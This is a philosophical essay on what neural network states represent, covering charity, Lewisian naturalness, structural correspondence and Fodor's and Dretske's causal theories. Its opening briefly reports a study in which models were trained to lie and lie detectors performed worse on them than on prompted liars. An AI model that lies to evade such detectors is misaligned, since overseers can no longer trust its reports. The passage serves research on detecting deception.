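Tests like this can distinguish Anna's beliefs from the facts of her story, but it is harder to say which beliefs are the model's own. In *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder asks whether the believer is the trained network, the network with a particular prompt, or one of the personas it can adopt. A chatbot's helpful assistant is one such persona, and in ordinary conversations the statements it believes and the statements that are true will nearly always be the same.

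The difference matters for lie detection. *Did You Lie?* trained 13 models to lie and used their written reasoning to verify what they believed. Lie detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 when models lied because a prompt told them to, but only 0.50–0.65 (0.5 is chance) on the models trained to lie. Perhaps the detectors had partly tracked signs of playing a dishonest role, which coincided with lying in the prompted models but not in the trained ones.

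### Substantive rationality

Robert Williams's *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021) summarizes a stronger version of charity from his 2020 book of the same name. He proposes that the correct interpretation of an agent's beliefs and desires is the one that makes the agent most rational. Rationality here includes both *structural rationality*, such as having consistent beliefs and choosing suitable means to one's ends, and *substantive rationality*, such as believing what the evidence supports and wanting things there is some reason to want.

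Pautz (2021) illustrates the difference with Sally, an early human without language, who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. We could interpret her as believing that there is a tomato in front of her and wanting to eat it, or as believing that there is a chunk of mud in front of her and wanting to eat mud. Picking it makes sense on both interpretations, so structural rationality gives us no reason to prefer either. Substantive rationality supports the first, because Sally's eyes give her evidence of a tomato and none of mud. Wilder makes a related point about language models. We can rationalize any behavior by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences, so we need some standard for what an agent ought to believe.

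The argument that works against mud does not work against a permuted assignment, at least if we judge beliefs and desires by the circumstances in which they would be true or satisfied. If we changed only the referent of Sally's "tomato" state, to owls, she would believe without evidence that there was an owl on the vine, and would reach for it in the pointless hope of eating an owl. But a proper permutation also changes what "on the vine" and "eat" apply to, so her whole belief is true in exactly the same circumstances as the belief that there is a tomato on the vine. Whatever she sees therefore rules out the same possibilities on both assignments, and picking the tomato satisfies her desire equally well.

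Williams (2021), in *Reply to Critics*, gives a different argument for these cases, based on how people generalize. Someone who sees many cats chase mice may conclude that cats chase mice, which sensibly explains what they saw. Under Putnam's assignment, "cat" applies to cherries in some possible worlds and to cats in others. A generalization about such an odd property is a poor explanation of anything, even if it is true in the same worlds as the ordinary one. The permuted assignment therefore represents the person as worse at responding to evidence, so charity favors the ordinary assignment.

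This is the most promising way for charity to rule out permutations, but it depends on the additional premise that some properties are better suited to explanation than others. Without that premise, the two generalizations would be equally reasonable.

Williams discusses Imogen Dickie's objection, which describes a world where this premise might not help. Sally sees red balls turn upward and concludes that all red balls do, but a demon is hitting the balls whenever it likes. Color explains nothing in this world, so redness seems no better suited to explanation than a permuted property. Yet Sally can surely still think about the ball in front of her. Williams replies that an explanation can be good without being true. Sally's is simple, fits what she has seen and uses the kind of property that does explain things in normal worlds. He acknowledges that this reply works only if a property's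 suitability for explanation is the same in every world.

Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, doubts that substantive rationality helps to fix content at all. We can easily imagine and interpret an amoral agent, and we can also interpret one that expects the future to be unlike the past, though it would behave oddly. An agent that rejects simple deductions or never takes the means to its ends is much harder to interpret. If Chalmers is right, the most reasonable interpretation need not be the correct one, and the argument's second premise is false when charity means substantive rationality.

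Chalmers suggests a simpler solution. Williams already assumes that perceptions have content before interpretation begins, so thoughts could inherit their referents from perceptions. When Sally sees two things one meter apart and accepts what she sees, her thought would be about the same relation as her perception. Williams answers that the permutation problem also arises for perception. Suppose that f is a permutation of objects, and that f(x) bears the relation S* to f(y) exactly when x is one meter from y. Then some two objects are one meter apart exactly when some two objects are related by S*. If we say that a perceptual state has the function of being caused by two objects being one meter apart, we can also say that it has the function of being caused by two objects being related by S*, unless our notion of function or causation distinguishes between necessarily equivalent descriptions.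 Chalmers's solution therefore needs a more fine-grained account of perception than the one Williams uses.

### A network's evidence and human standards

To judge whether a network's beliefs are reasonable, we have to know what its evidence is. Herrmann and Levinstein count both its training data and its prompts as evidence. Prompts are the easier case because we can change them and see whether the network's states change as reasonable beliefs would. Training data affects the network by altering its weights, and it is debatable whether altering weights to improve predictions counts as responding to evidence.

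We also have to decide what the network's evidence is about. Suppose the training text includes "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The evidence might be that the tower is in Paris, as it would be for a reader who trusted the source, and then a belief about the tower is immediately reasonable. Or the evidence might be only that these words appeared in this order. Then a belief about text is safer, although a real tower in Paris might be the best explanation of why so many texts agree. So before an interpreter can use reasonableness to decide whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature is about the bridge or about mentions of it, they have to decide whether the network's evidence is about bridges or about mentions of them.

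Substantive rationality may rule out cherries and quarks as referents, but it still leaves four possible boards for Othello-GPT. Suppose the model's evidence is the order of its move tokens, and that a board with discs on it best explains that order. The same board rotated 180 degrees or reflected across either diagonal explains the transcripts equally well, with equally simple rules and equally ordinary properties.

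It is also unclear whose standards of reasonableness to use. Williams points out that our theories of justification are designed for human beings and often take human psychology for granted. He thinks we could make similar predictions about an alien mind only if we had either an account of its structure and of what rationality is for it, or a theory of rationality that didn't depend on those details. We don't currently have either one.

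Structure matters because Williams originally required a separate inner state for each belief. Pautz objected with an imaginary twin of an early human. The twin has the same experiences and behavior, and surely still has beliefs, but its brain is a connectionist network that does not divide into a separate state for each one. Williams accepted this and revised the theory. An interpreter now has to identify the kind of structure a thinker has, such as sentence-like or map-like, and then find the most rational interpretation of that kind. The structure of an artificial network is hard to identify because many algorithms and state mappings can fit the same activations.

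Herrmann and Levinstein decided against replacing accuracy with reasonableness as a criterion, partly because reasonableness is hard to test. They would have to say which falsehoods a model should believe after reading most of the high-quality text on the internet. They accept that reasonableness is philosophically appealing, since whoever controls a model's training data could trick it into terrible beliefs that its evidence nevertheless supported well.

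Human standards of reasonable belief may not apply to a system that predicts text. If a person reads the same claim on a thousand websites that all copied it from one source, the copies should barely raise their confidence in it. A text predictor should take every copy into account, because a sentence that people have copied a thousand times is likely to appear again. If the copies make a network very confident, we can't judge whether it is being reasonable until we know whether its states are about the world or about text.

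## Natural categories and shared structure as tie-breakers

Robert Williams's argument against permuted referents assumed that some properties are better suited to explanation than others. Lewis had already answered Putnam with a similar premise. Lewis observed that most of the things we could refer to are jumbles, such as the object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. A minority follow real similarities and differences in nature. Lewis proposed that these *natural* things and classes are better candidates for reference, whatever we say or think about them. He credits the idea to G. H. Merrill, who recommended it to realists but was not a realist. The idea is now known as *reference magnetism*, as if natural properties attracted our words.

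### Green, grue and a list of exceptions

Naturalness comes in degrees. Lewis ranks the class of silver things above the class of metal things, with green things lower and "grue" things (green until some future date and blue afterwards) lower still. The correct assignment of referents best balances naturalness and fit. In Lewis's 1984 paper, fit means making our whole theory of the world come out true.

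Suppose a feature in an image classifier is active on nearly all pictures of green things, but has also been active on forty photographs with nothing green in them. We give each candidate for what the feature represents two invented scores, one for how well it fits all the pictures tried so far and one for how contrived it is. Its total score is the fit minus r times the contrivance, where r sets how heavily contrivance counts against fit.

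| Candidate content | Fit | Contrivance | Total if r = 1 | Total if r = 0.05 | Total if r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 96 | 2 | 94 | 95.9 | −104 |
| Grue (green until 2031, then blue) | 96 | 6 | 90 | 95.7 | −504 |
| Green, or in one of the forty photographs | 99 | 32 | 67 | 97.4 | −3,101 |
| Silver | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9.95 | −90 |

At a rate of 1, "green" wins. It fits the pictures as well as "grue" and is less contrived. The candidate with the list of exceptions fits slightly better than "green" but is far more contrived.

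The second case, where naturalness outweighs fit, matters more for neural networks because it leaves room for mistakes. If only fit counted, we could always build a network's errors into the content of its states and conclude that it never made any. Lewis discusses a similar problem, taken from Saul Kripke, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). "Quaddition" is just like addition for small numbers, but the answer is 5 whenever one of the numbers exceeds a certain bound. A pupil's dispositions may not settle whether the pupil intends to add or to quadd, since someone faced with huge numbers might give up. Lewis answers that adding is a way of going on doing the same thing, whereas quadding is "worse by a disjunction". Llama 3.1 8B occasionally gets two-digit sums wrong, and we could describe it as perfectly computing a strange function that differs from addition in just those cases.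 Naturalness supports the ordinary description, that it adds and sometimes gets the answer wrong.

*New Work* also applies the idea to beliefs and desires, where a different kind of shuffle creates a problem. Call two possible worlds equivalent if a person has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. In one, soup stays soup when nobody is looking. In the other, it turns into a kangaroo (the example is Wolfgang Schwarz's). Suppose we interpret Mary as giving the first world a probability of 0.50 and the second almost none. If we swap the two worlds' probabilities, along with the values she places on them, the new interpretation predicts exactly the same choices, even though it has Mary expecting the soup to turn into a kangaroo. Lewis's remedy is to build naturalness into charity. An interpreter should presume that people expect things to be green rather than grue, and that they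 want a long life, rather than a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case a life lasting an even number of weeks.

### "Just more theory"

Putnam would dismiss this constraint, like any other, as just more theory to reinterpret. If we add the sentence "'Cat' refers to a natural class" to our theory, we can still make it true under the permuted assignments by reinterpreting "natural" and "refers" along with the theory's other terms.

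Lewis answers that the referents themselves must be natural, whether or not a sentence saying so comes out true. Similarly, if a building code requires doors to be 80 centimeters wide, redefining "centimeter" can make "This door is 80 centimeters wide" true of a narrow door, but a wheelchair still won't fit through it.

Lewis also explains why Putnam's reply is hard to beat in an argument. A challenger asks how words can have determinate referents, and a respondent describes a constraint. The challenger then asks how the words in that description got their referents. Any answer invites the same question, so the respondent can never win the argument. But the respondent may still have described the constraint correctly, in words that refer determinately because of that constraint.

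According to Lewis, a deeper reason the reply is tempting is that we may think our own intentions decide how our language works. If they did, a constraint on reference would hold only because we had adopted it, and we could adopt it only by saying or thinking something, which would indeed be more theory. Lewis concludes that our intentions don't decide this. This is easier to accept for a neural network than for a person, since few people would suppose that a network chooses how its features refer. However, Lewis's answer establishes only that a constraint could fix reference. It gives no independent reason to think that naturalness is the right constraint.

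### Setting the exchange rate

In the invented example, "green" beats "grue" at any rate above zero because they fit equally well, but the other results depend on the rate. Below 0.1, the list of exceptions wins. Above 86, the feature is about silver things, even though it hardly ever responds to them. Lewis admits that the trade-off is vague and accepts that this will leave some reference moderately indeterminate. A rate that was vague between, say, 0.5 and 2 would do no harm here. But we know that the rate should be in that range only because we already think the feature is about green things. When the content of a feature is in dispute, we have no agreed answer to set the rate by.

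On Lewis's official account, naturalness does not unfairly favor human categories. Lewis thinks that physics discovers the most natural properties, such as mass and charge, and that other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in those terms. Both "cat" and "hexadecimal color code" are therefore much less natural than mass or charge. Lewis also allows a contrived property to be the referent if it fits much better. The word "grue" refers to a contrived property, and we understand it. Similarly, a network whose training rewarded it for detecting grue things could have a state about grue.

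Relying on naturalness is more worrying when a feature almost fits a familiar category. Suppose a feature seems to mean "dangerous request" but is also active on forty apparently harmless prompts. Those responses could be mistakes, or the network could be using a category that people have no word for and that its training made useful. A preference for natural categories will lead us to choose the familiar one and treat the forty responses as errors. If the network is actually using the unfamiliar category, an overseer who trusts the label will misunderstand it in exactly the cases where their classifications differ.

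Naturalness also can't break a tie between equally natural rivals. Lewis concedes that rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts are only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. The four symmetric boards for Othello-GPT are equally natural. Robert Williams explains how such ties can arise. If the shortest definition of a property takes n symbols, the obvious way to define its permuted counterpart takes at least n + 1, because it has to mention the permutation too. This usually counts against the permuted assignment, but there may be a shorter definition where the domain has a symmetry. Williams's examples are the complex numbers and a universe that repeats itself. He thinks we can live with indeterminacy in such unusual cases, but symmetry is not unusual in the small artificial worlds that researchers use to study networks.

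Naturalness gives us little evidence about whether the Golden Gate Bridge feature represents the bridge or mentions and pictures of it, because we can apply this test without examining the network. The test seems to favor the bridge, since "mention or picture of the bridge" contains "the bridge" and so takes longer to define. But the same reasoning would favor a thing over mentions of it whenever the two fit equally well, even in a program that only counted how often a name appeared in a text.

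### Two criticisms of magnetism

Williams's main objection in 2007 was that Lewis's measure of naturalness could make our words refer to numbers. He starts from the fact that a consistent theory in a simple formal language can be made true of any objects, as long as there are enough of them. For example, "something is a dog and something is not a dog" is true if the only objects are the numbers 0 and 1 and "dog" applies only to 0.

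Suppose that everything people consider too obvious to question could be true of a finite collection of numbers. We could then specify an assignment by listing the numbers that each word applies to. This list would have an enormous but finite length, m. The ordinary assignment, on which "dog" applies to dogs, also takes very long to specify, because it requires a definition of dogs in terms of fundamental particles.

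Williams then imagines a world exactly like ours down to the level of quarks, except that its quarks are made of smaller particles. In another world those particles are made of still smaller ones, and so on. Each extra layer lengthens the definition of "dog" without affecting the list of numbers. After enough layers, the ordinary assignment takes more than m symbols, and the numerical one ranks above it. The people in that world talk and behave just as we do, but their names for each other refer to numbers. Williams adds that, for all we know, our own world has that many layers.

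Williams directs the argument at the version of the theory in which fit means making accepted sentences true, and leaves open whether other versions escape it. The argument also depends on the assumption that only fundamental properties are perfectly natural. If being a dog could be perfectly natural in its own right, extra layers of particles would make no difference. Williams regards allowing this as a large extra commitment in metaphysics. In practice, anyone who scored a network's features for naturalness would have to make a similar assumption, since nobody can define "green" in terms of quarks. They would probably start from ordinary words, which would again raise the worry about favoring human categories.

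In *Against magnetism* (2014), Schwarz argues that there is no evidence Lewis ever endorsed magnetism about words, and that his own account of language gives good reasons to reject it. This contradicts what Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, calls the orthodox interpretation. In a later reply to critics, *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz suggests that Lewis was only showing Putnam how to avoid the paradox on Putnam's own terms. Lewis himself derived word meanings from people's beliefs and expectations, so naturalness would affect those meanings only indirectly, by helping to determine what the beliefs are.

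Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, objects to the theory by imagining a community with only three sentences: "It's raining", "It's snowing" and "The sun is shining". These work well for discussing the weather. But if the community's whole theory is "It's snowing", almost any true, natural content will fit it, including that grass is green. A network with only a few states would have the same problem.

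Schwarz also asks why naturalness should matter at all, and why the correct assignment should be the most natural one that fits rather than the second-most natural. Williams suggests an answer on Lewis's behalf. Scientists reject a theory that includes a superfluous law, say about what atoms would do if they traveled faster than light, because a simpler theory fits the facts equally well. If the correct assignment is the one given by the best theory of a system, then simplicity should count there too, and Lewis explains simplicity partly in terms of natural properties. This is a reasonable motive for preferring natural contents, although it assumes that facts about content work like laws of nature.

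Schwarz thinks Lewis could manage without a general principle of naturalness, because common sense already includes more specific principles, such as that people don't want soup that turns into a kangaroo. But we have far fewer common-sense principles about language models than about people, so someone interpreting a network can't rely on them instead.

### Newman's objection to bare structure

We could look for a pattern in the world that matches the relations among a network's states, instead of comparing candidate referents one at a time. Iwan Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) reviews several such matches. Abdou and colleagues gave color words to three language models trained on text and compared the resulting activations with a standard three-dimensional map of how colors look. Words for similar colors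 tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in other models along which historical events were arranged by date. One could conclude that the models' states are about colors and dates because the states are arranged in the same way as the colors and dates.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a famous objection to this kind of reasoning in 1928, when he criticized Bertrand Russell's view that we know little about the external world except its structure. Suppose a network has three states, which we label "red", "orange" and "yellow", and the only fact about them is that "orange" is next to each of the others. Now take a teapot, the Moon and the number 7. Let f pair "red" with the teapot, "orange" with the Moon and "yellow" with 7. If R is the relation of being next to each other in the network, we can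 define a relation S among the three objects:

S = {(f(x), f(y)) : R(x, y)}

S holds between the teapot and the Moon, and between the Moon and 7, so the objects have exactly the same structure as the states. We could define such a relation on any three objects. So if we say that *some* relation in the world matches the network's structure, we are saying only that the world contains at least three things. With a million states, we would be saying only that it contains at least a million. Unlike Putnam's argument, this one doesn't need to start from an ordinary assignment.

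Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, replies that matches with language models are not trivial, because researchers fix the measure of distance between states in advance. This isn't enough on its own, because Newman's construction also keeps the relation inside the network fixed and invents only the relation in the world. But Søgaard adds that a model of the world must, by definition, use interpretable relations, such as distance in time or one thing being a kind of another. This does answer Newman. If we decide beforehand that the relation among colors is how similar they look, the match could have failed, so finding it is informative. We still need a reason for choosing that relation over S. Lewis would say that it is more natural, so a structural theory of reference seems to need naturalness or some other constraint to select the relation.

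### Models that agree with each other

Researchers have found similar structures in separately trained models. One way to measure this is to give two models the same inputs and compare which pairs of inputs each model represents as similar. For a model f, let K_f(x, y) be the similarity between its activations on inputs x and y. Two models f and g are aligned if K_f and K_g are high for the same pairs and low for the same pairs, even if their activations have nothing else in common. According to Landau and Keren, Huh and colleagues found in 2024 that this alignment increases as models get larger and better, including between models with different architectures and between models of text and images. Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that models converge because they are all approximating the same underlying reality.

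Researchers can sometimes match two models' states without being told which inputs correspond. Suppose that in one model the state for "dog" is at a distance of 2 from "wolf" and 8 from "teapot", and "wolf" is 9 from "teapot". A second model has three unlabeled states, P, Q and R, with P 8 from Q, Q 2 from R, and P 9 from R. Of the six ways to pair the states, only one preserves all the distances. Q must be "dog", because it is the only state at distances of 2 and 8 from the others, so R is "wolf" and P is "teapot". If "dog" and "wolf" had both been 9 from "teapot", two pairings would have worked equally well, and symmetry would again have produced a tie.

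Real models have many more states and match only approximately, but Søgaard reports that the method works well enough to extract bilingual dictionaries and support machine translation without paired examples. Søgaard also cites Jha and colleagues (2025) on the geometry that language models with different architectures share. Simple linear maps can also connect language models to image models. Because the matching procedure uses no labels, these results are good evidence that the similarities are not just a product of researchers' labeling.

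How far the convergence goes is in some doubt. In a 2026 paper that Landau and Keren summarize, Gröger and colleagues proved that larger models create more opportunities for accidental correlations. When they controlled for this, many of the reported effects disappeared. Some local similarities remained, so models may represent the same items as close neighbors without sharing an overall structure. Similar activations also don't guarantee similar computations. For instance, Sun and Toneva's test suggested that GPT-2 and Pythia models handle the same simple task in different ways.

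Even perfect agreement between models would not settle what their representations refer to. Two language models might arrange their color words alike because they both represent colors, or because they both represent how people use color words, which itself reflects how colors look. Similarly, if two copies of Othello-GPT matched on every disc, we still couldn't tell which of the four boards their states were about.

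Matching a language model with an image model seems more promising because images are more closely connected to the things they show, but the match is still between two sets of internal states. Søgaard distinguishes weak reference, to another representation of the world, from strong reference, to the world itself, and claims empirical support only for the weak kind. A match could help us extend content from the image model to the language model if we already knew that the image model's "dog" state was about dogs and not about pictures of dogs, but we would have to learn that from something other than the match.

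### Structure that the system uses

Iwan Williams argues that a structural match can give states their content only if the system *exploits* it. The standard example is a rat's place cells, brain cells that each become active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighboring places tend to be active together, so the connections among them match the layout of the area. On several models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal, and this works because the connections match the layout.

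Exploitation requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the relation among its internal states, and that the system's success depend on how well that relation matches the one in the world. Suppose a person's neurons differed slightly in color, and the pattern of shades matched something outside the brain. The pattern would not represent that thing, because nothing in the brain responds to the color of neurons. Or suppose the distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain matched the distances among some asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responded to the distances among the patterns, its success in catching prey would not depend on their match with the asteroids. This second requirement rules out most of the relations that Newman's construction produces.

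Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first requirement. Merullo and colleagues found that when models answer questions about capital cities, certain layers add a particular vector to the activations, which changes the output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the team added the same vector as the model processed "China", the model tended to favor "Beijing", though the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams treats the result as suggestive, because it shows that adding a vector affects the output but not that the model compares the positions of its states.

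The second requirement is harder to test in a model that deals only with text, because we first have to say what counts as success. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people hadn't heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people were likely to write. Williams argues that the standard depends on the model's training, and that a model trained only to predict text succeeds when its predictions are probable. Even so, such a model might work out what people will write by first representing the facts.

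Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model exploits a match between its activations and the facts. The best-known cities of some countries, such as Sydney in Australia and Lagos in Nigeria, are not their capitals. For these countries, the structure of text may differ from the structure of the facts, since "Australia" may appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the facts or the patterns in text more closely, and see which change improves its performance more. If adjusting some layer to match the facts helps more, the model is probably exploiting that match, even if its task is only to predict text.

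Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They pushed two models' activations for city names toward or away from the values that a probe associated with the cities' true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the right country, while pushing them closer helped a little. Williams points out that the team scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had been trained only to predict text, and that they didn't try the same thing with a structure taken from the text. Søgaard is more confident that models already meet the condition, because models perform better when their structure is closer to that of other languages or knowledge bases. But a model that learned the patterns in text unusually well would probably have both a closer match and better performance, so this correlation can't replace the experiment.

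The experiment works only where the rival structures differ in a way that affects the system's success. The four Othello boards don't, since the network's success at finding legal moves depends equally on its match with each of them. It is also unclear what "depends on" means when several matches could explain the same success. Søgaard reports an objection from the philosopher Frances Egan that choosing the most direct explanation seems to rely on pragmatic judgments about simplicity. If she is right, requiring a system to use its structure doesn't avoid the problem of the exchange rate, because we would again have to decide how much simplicity should count.

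## Causal and informational accounts

Causal accounts hold that a state is about dogs because dogs cause it in the right way, and they differ mainly over what the right way is. Dennis Stampe helped to start these accounts in 1977. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* introduces them with a photograph of Judy, who has an identical twin, Trudy. The photograph looks just as much like Trudy, but it is of Judy, apparently because Judy was in front of the camera. On causal accounts, causes likewise determine what a state is about when resemblance and shared structure leave it open.

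Labeling a feature by the inputs that activate it relies on an informal causal account. As Chalmers describes the reasoning, if a unit typically fires in response to cats, this suggests that it represents cats. Researchers labeled the Golden Gate Bridge feature this way. They gave most weight to its strongest activations, which is in effect a proposal about which causes determine what the feature represents. Claude itself helped judge what the texts and pictures were about, which Chalmers finds somewhat questionable. A causal theorist would object too, because a causal theory aims to explain how anything gets content without assuming that something, here Claude, already has it.

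### Dretske and the disjunction problem

Fred Dretske's account (1981) starts from information. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, report his definition, a state s carries the information that p, given suitable background conditions, if and only if

P(p | s) = 1

Suppose we test an image classifier on 10,000 photographs, of which 1,000 show a dog and 100 show a fox. One unit is active on 950 of the dogs, 50 of the foxes and nothing else.

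| What the photograph shows | Probability before we check the unit | Probability if the unit is active |
|---|---|---|
| A dog | 10% | 95% |
| A fox | 1% | 5% |
| A dog or a fox | 11% | 100% |

By Dretske's definition, the active unit carries the information that the photograph shows a dog or a fox, but not that it shows a dog. If the unit represents whatever it carries information about, it represents "dog or fox", so its activation in response to a fox is never an error. This is the disjunction problem, which Jerry Fodor made famous in 1984. Some theorists require only that a state raise the probability of what it represents. The unit could then represent dogs, but its activation also makes a fox five times as likely, so it would represent foxes as well.

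Dretske's solution relies on the period in which a system learns to use a state. The state represents dogs if, at the end of that period, it carried the information that a dog was present. A teacher makes sure that the learner responds only to real dogs, seen clearly. If a fox triggers the state after the lessons end, the state misrepresents the fox as a dog.

Fodor objected that people have no clear point at which they stop learning. He also argued that if a fox had turned up just before the lessons ended, it would have triggered the state, so we could equally well say that the learner had learned "dog or fox". Answering that the teacher meant to teach "dog" does not help, because that explains the learner's content by assuming the teacher's.

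The complaint about when learning stops largely doesn't apply to a network with fixed weights. The complaint about the fox applies more strongly, because engineers often save copies of a network during training, and we could show foxes to the last copy saved before training ended. That copy would almost certainly respond to the same foxes as the finished network. A defender of Dretske could say that if those foxes had been in the training set, labeled "fox", training would have weakened the response. That may be right, but it explains the unit's content by what training selected for, as teleosemantics does.

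### Fodor's solution, tested on a bridge feature

Fodor's own solution, from 1987, doesn't need a learning period. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate it with a mule that someone has painted to look like a zebra. The mule can trigger your concept of a zebra, but only because zebras trigger it. Zebras would still trigger it if painted mules didn't. According to Fodor, a state S means X if it meets three conditions:

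- It is a law that Xs cause S.
- If anything else, Y, also causes S, that connection depends on the connection between X and S, and not the other way round.
- The dependence holds at a single time, so breaking the connection between X and S would immediately break the one between Y and S.

Putnam's *A Theory of Reference* explains that "law" here means a generalization that holds other things being equal, like those in geology. The condition about time rules out cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a bell only because they had previously salivated at food. Salivation doesn't mean food, so a past dependence is not enough.

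The Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. On Fodor's account, these responses are errors if they depend on the response to the Golden Gate Bridge and not the reverse. We can test this in a network by cutting connections. To see how the test would work, suppose that the feature f simply combines two earlier features, b for suspension bridges and s for San Francisco, each of which is 0 or 1:

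f = max(0, b + s − 0.5)

| Change to the network | Golden Gate Bridge (b = 1, s = 1) | Brooklyn Bridge (b = 1, s = 0) | Alcatraz (b = 0, s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cut the connection from b | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cut the connection from s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cut both connections | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a unit that blocks f when b and s are both active | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

We can cut connections so that the feature stops responding to the Brooklyn Bridge but still responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Any cut that removes the response to the Golden Gate Bridge, however, also removes the other two. The response to the Brooklyn Bridge therefore depends on the response to the Golden Gate Bridge and not the reverse, as Fodor's account requires, so the label "Golden Gate Bridge" passes his test. If the feature had still responded to the Brooklyn Bridge after losing its response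 to the Golden Gate Bridge, the Brooklyn Bridge would have had an independent route to the feature, and a broader label would have been better.

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the test. If we add a blocking unit instead of cutting connections, the response to the Golden Gate Bridge disappears and the others remain. Putnam raises the same difficulty for the word "cat". Fodor has to say that if pictures of cats didn't prompt people to say "cat", cats themselves still would. Putnam replies that pictures would most plausibly lose this effect if most people had no idea what cats look like, and then cats would lose it too. The result of the test depends on which way of breaking the connection departs least from how things actually are. Deleting a connection seems a smaller change to a network than adding a unit, but Fodor's theory gives no way to measure this.

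Another problem, as Adams and Aizawa pointed out, is that a microelectrode could trigger a brain state whether or not dogs do, so Fodor's condition about other causes would rarely hold. Interpretability researchers often do something similar. When Anthropic's team amplified the bridge feature, its activation didn't depend on its response to bridges. If Fodor's conditions are taken strictly, no feature that researchers can steer meets them. The obvious repair is to count only causes that reach the feature through the network's ordinary inputs. That seems reasonable, but it needs some justification beyond giving the answer we want.

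### Which link in the chain

Suppose we have ruled out that a unit in an image classifier is about foxes. A dog reflects light into a camera, the camera stores a grid of pixels, the classifier's early layers respond to fur and ears, and the unit becomes active. The distance problem is that every link in this chain helps cause the activation, so the unit could be about the dog, the pattern of pixels, or the fur and ears. Stampe's idea that only causes under normal conditions count doesn't solve this, because the pixels also help cause the activation in good light.

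The chain is longer for a model trained on text. Something happens, a writer forms a belief about it and chooses words, software splits the words into tokens, and the tokens cause activations. Consider a state that becomes active when a model processes the sentence "The bridge is closed". Whether the state is accurate depends on which link it is about:

| What happened | If it means "the bridge is closed" | If it means "the writer thinks so" | If it means "the text says so" |
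|---|---|---|---|
| The reporter saw that the bridge was closed | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| The reporter believed a false rumor | Inaccurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| The reporter knew it was open but left out the word "not" | Inaccurate | Inaccurate | Accurate |

Information favors the near end of the chain. If the network learns about the state of the bridge, O, only through the tokens, T, then its activations h can't carry more information about the bridge than about the tokens:

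I(O; h) ≤ I(T; h)

A rule that a state is about whatever it carries most information about could therefore never favor the bridge over the text.

Fodor's conditions have a similar bias, which he discussed himself. If everyone renamed the bridge, it would no longer activate the feature, but the old name still would. If we disabled the feature's response to the name, we would also break its connection with the bridge. The bridge's effect depends on the name's effect and not the reverse, so under his conditions the feature would be about the name.

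This wrongly assumes that the bridge can affect the feature in only one way. It can do so through its English name, its Greek name or a photograph, and disabling one leaves the others. There may then be no connection on which all the others depend, in which case Fodor's conditions would give the feature no content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about the sights and sounds of a dog. Someone could also treat all the names and pictures as a single cause, "mention or picture of the bridge", which brings back the original difficulty. To rule out this single cause, we would have to argue that such a mixed collection is too unnatural to appear in a law.

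Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a long causal chain doesn't prevent a model from representing things outside the text. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing causes activations in the model. They add that a causal theory has to allow for several kinds of causal structure. A barometer's reading can represent a coming storm even though neither causes the other, since a drop in air pressure causes both. This is a good reply to the claim that a text-trained model couldn't represent cats, but it leaves open when a state is about cats and when it is about writing.

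Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences from a process with hidden states. The hidden state determined how likely each visible symbol was, but the networks saw only the symbols. Their activations encoded how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far, and contained information about symbols beyond the next one. The networks had clearly learned something about the process behind their data. Yet the probabilities they encoded can be calculated from the symbols alone, so the activations also summarize the sequence. Even in this very favorable case, we can read the activations as being about either the process or the sequence.

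Putnam argues that which link in a causal chain counts as *the* cause depends on our interests. If John ignores his doctor's advice, eats badly, never exercises and has a heart attack, we may say that his habits caused it or that his high blood pressure did, depending on the context. A bridge inspector and a newspaper's proofreader might likewise pick out different causes of the same activation. If the activation's content were whatever they picked out as its cause, it would depend on the interpreter, which Fodor wanted to avoid.

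### Twin Earth and identical networks

Causal accounts also explain how two networks with identical weights could differ in their referents if one was trained here and the other on Putnam's Twin Earth, which has XYZ in place of H₂O. Suppose that everything people wrote on Earth before modern chemistry had a letter-for-letter duplicate on Twin Earth. If we train one network on each collection, with the same design, random starting weights and order of texts, the two end up with identical weights, and the same feature becomes active when either one processes "water". The only difference is that the word's causal history begins with H₂O on Earth and with XYZ on Twin Earth. Mandelkern and Linzen stress that beliefs about chemistry can't explain the difference in reference, since nobody on either planet had any.

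Fodor's conditions don't easily yield the result that an Earth speaker's "water" state refers to H₂O and not XYZ. XYZ would activate the state just as well as H₂O does, and because the speaker can't distinguish the two, we couldn't break one connection without breaking the other. Since the dependence runs both ways, the state doesn't meet Fodor's conditions for either liquid.

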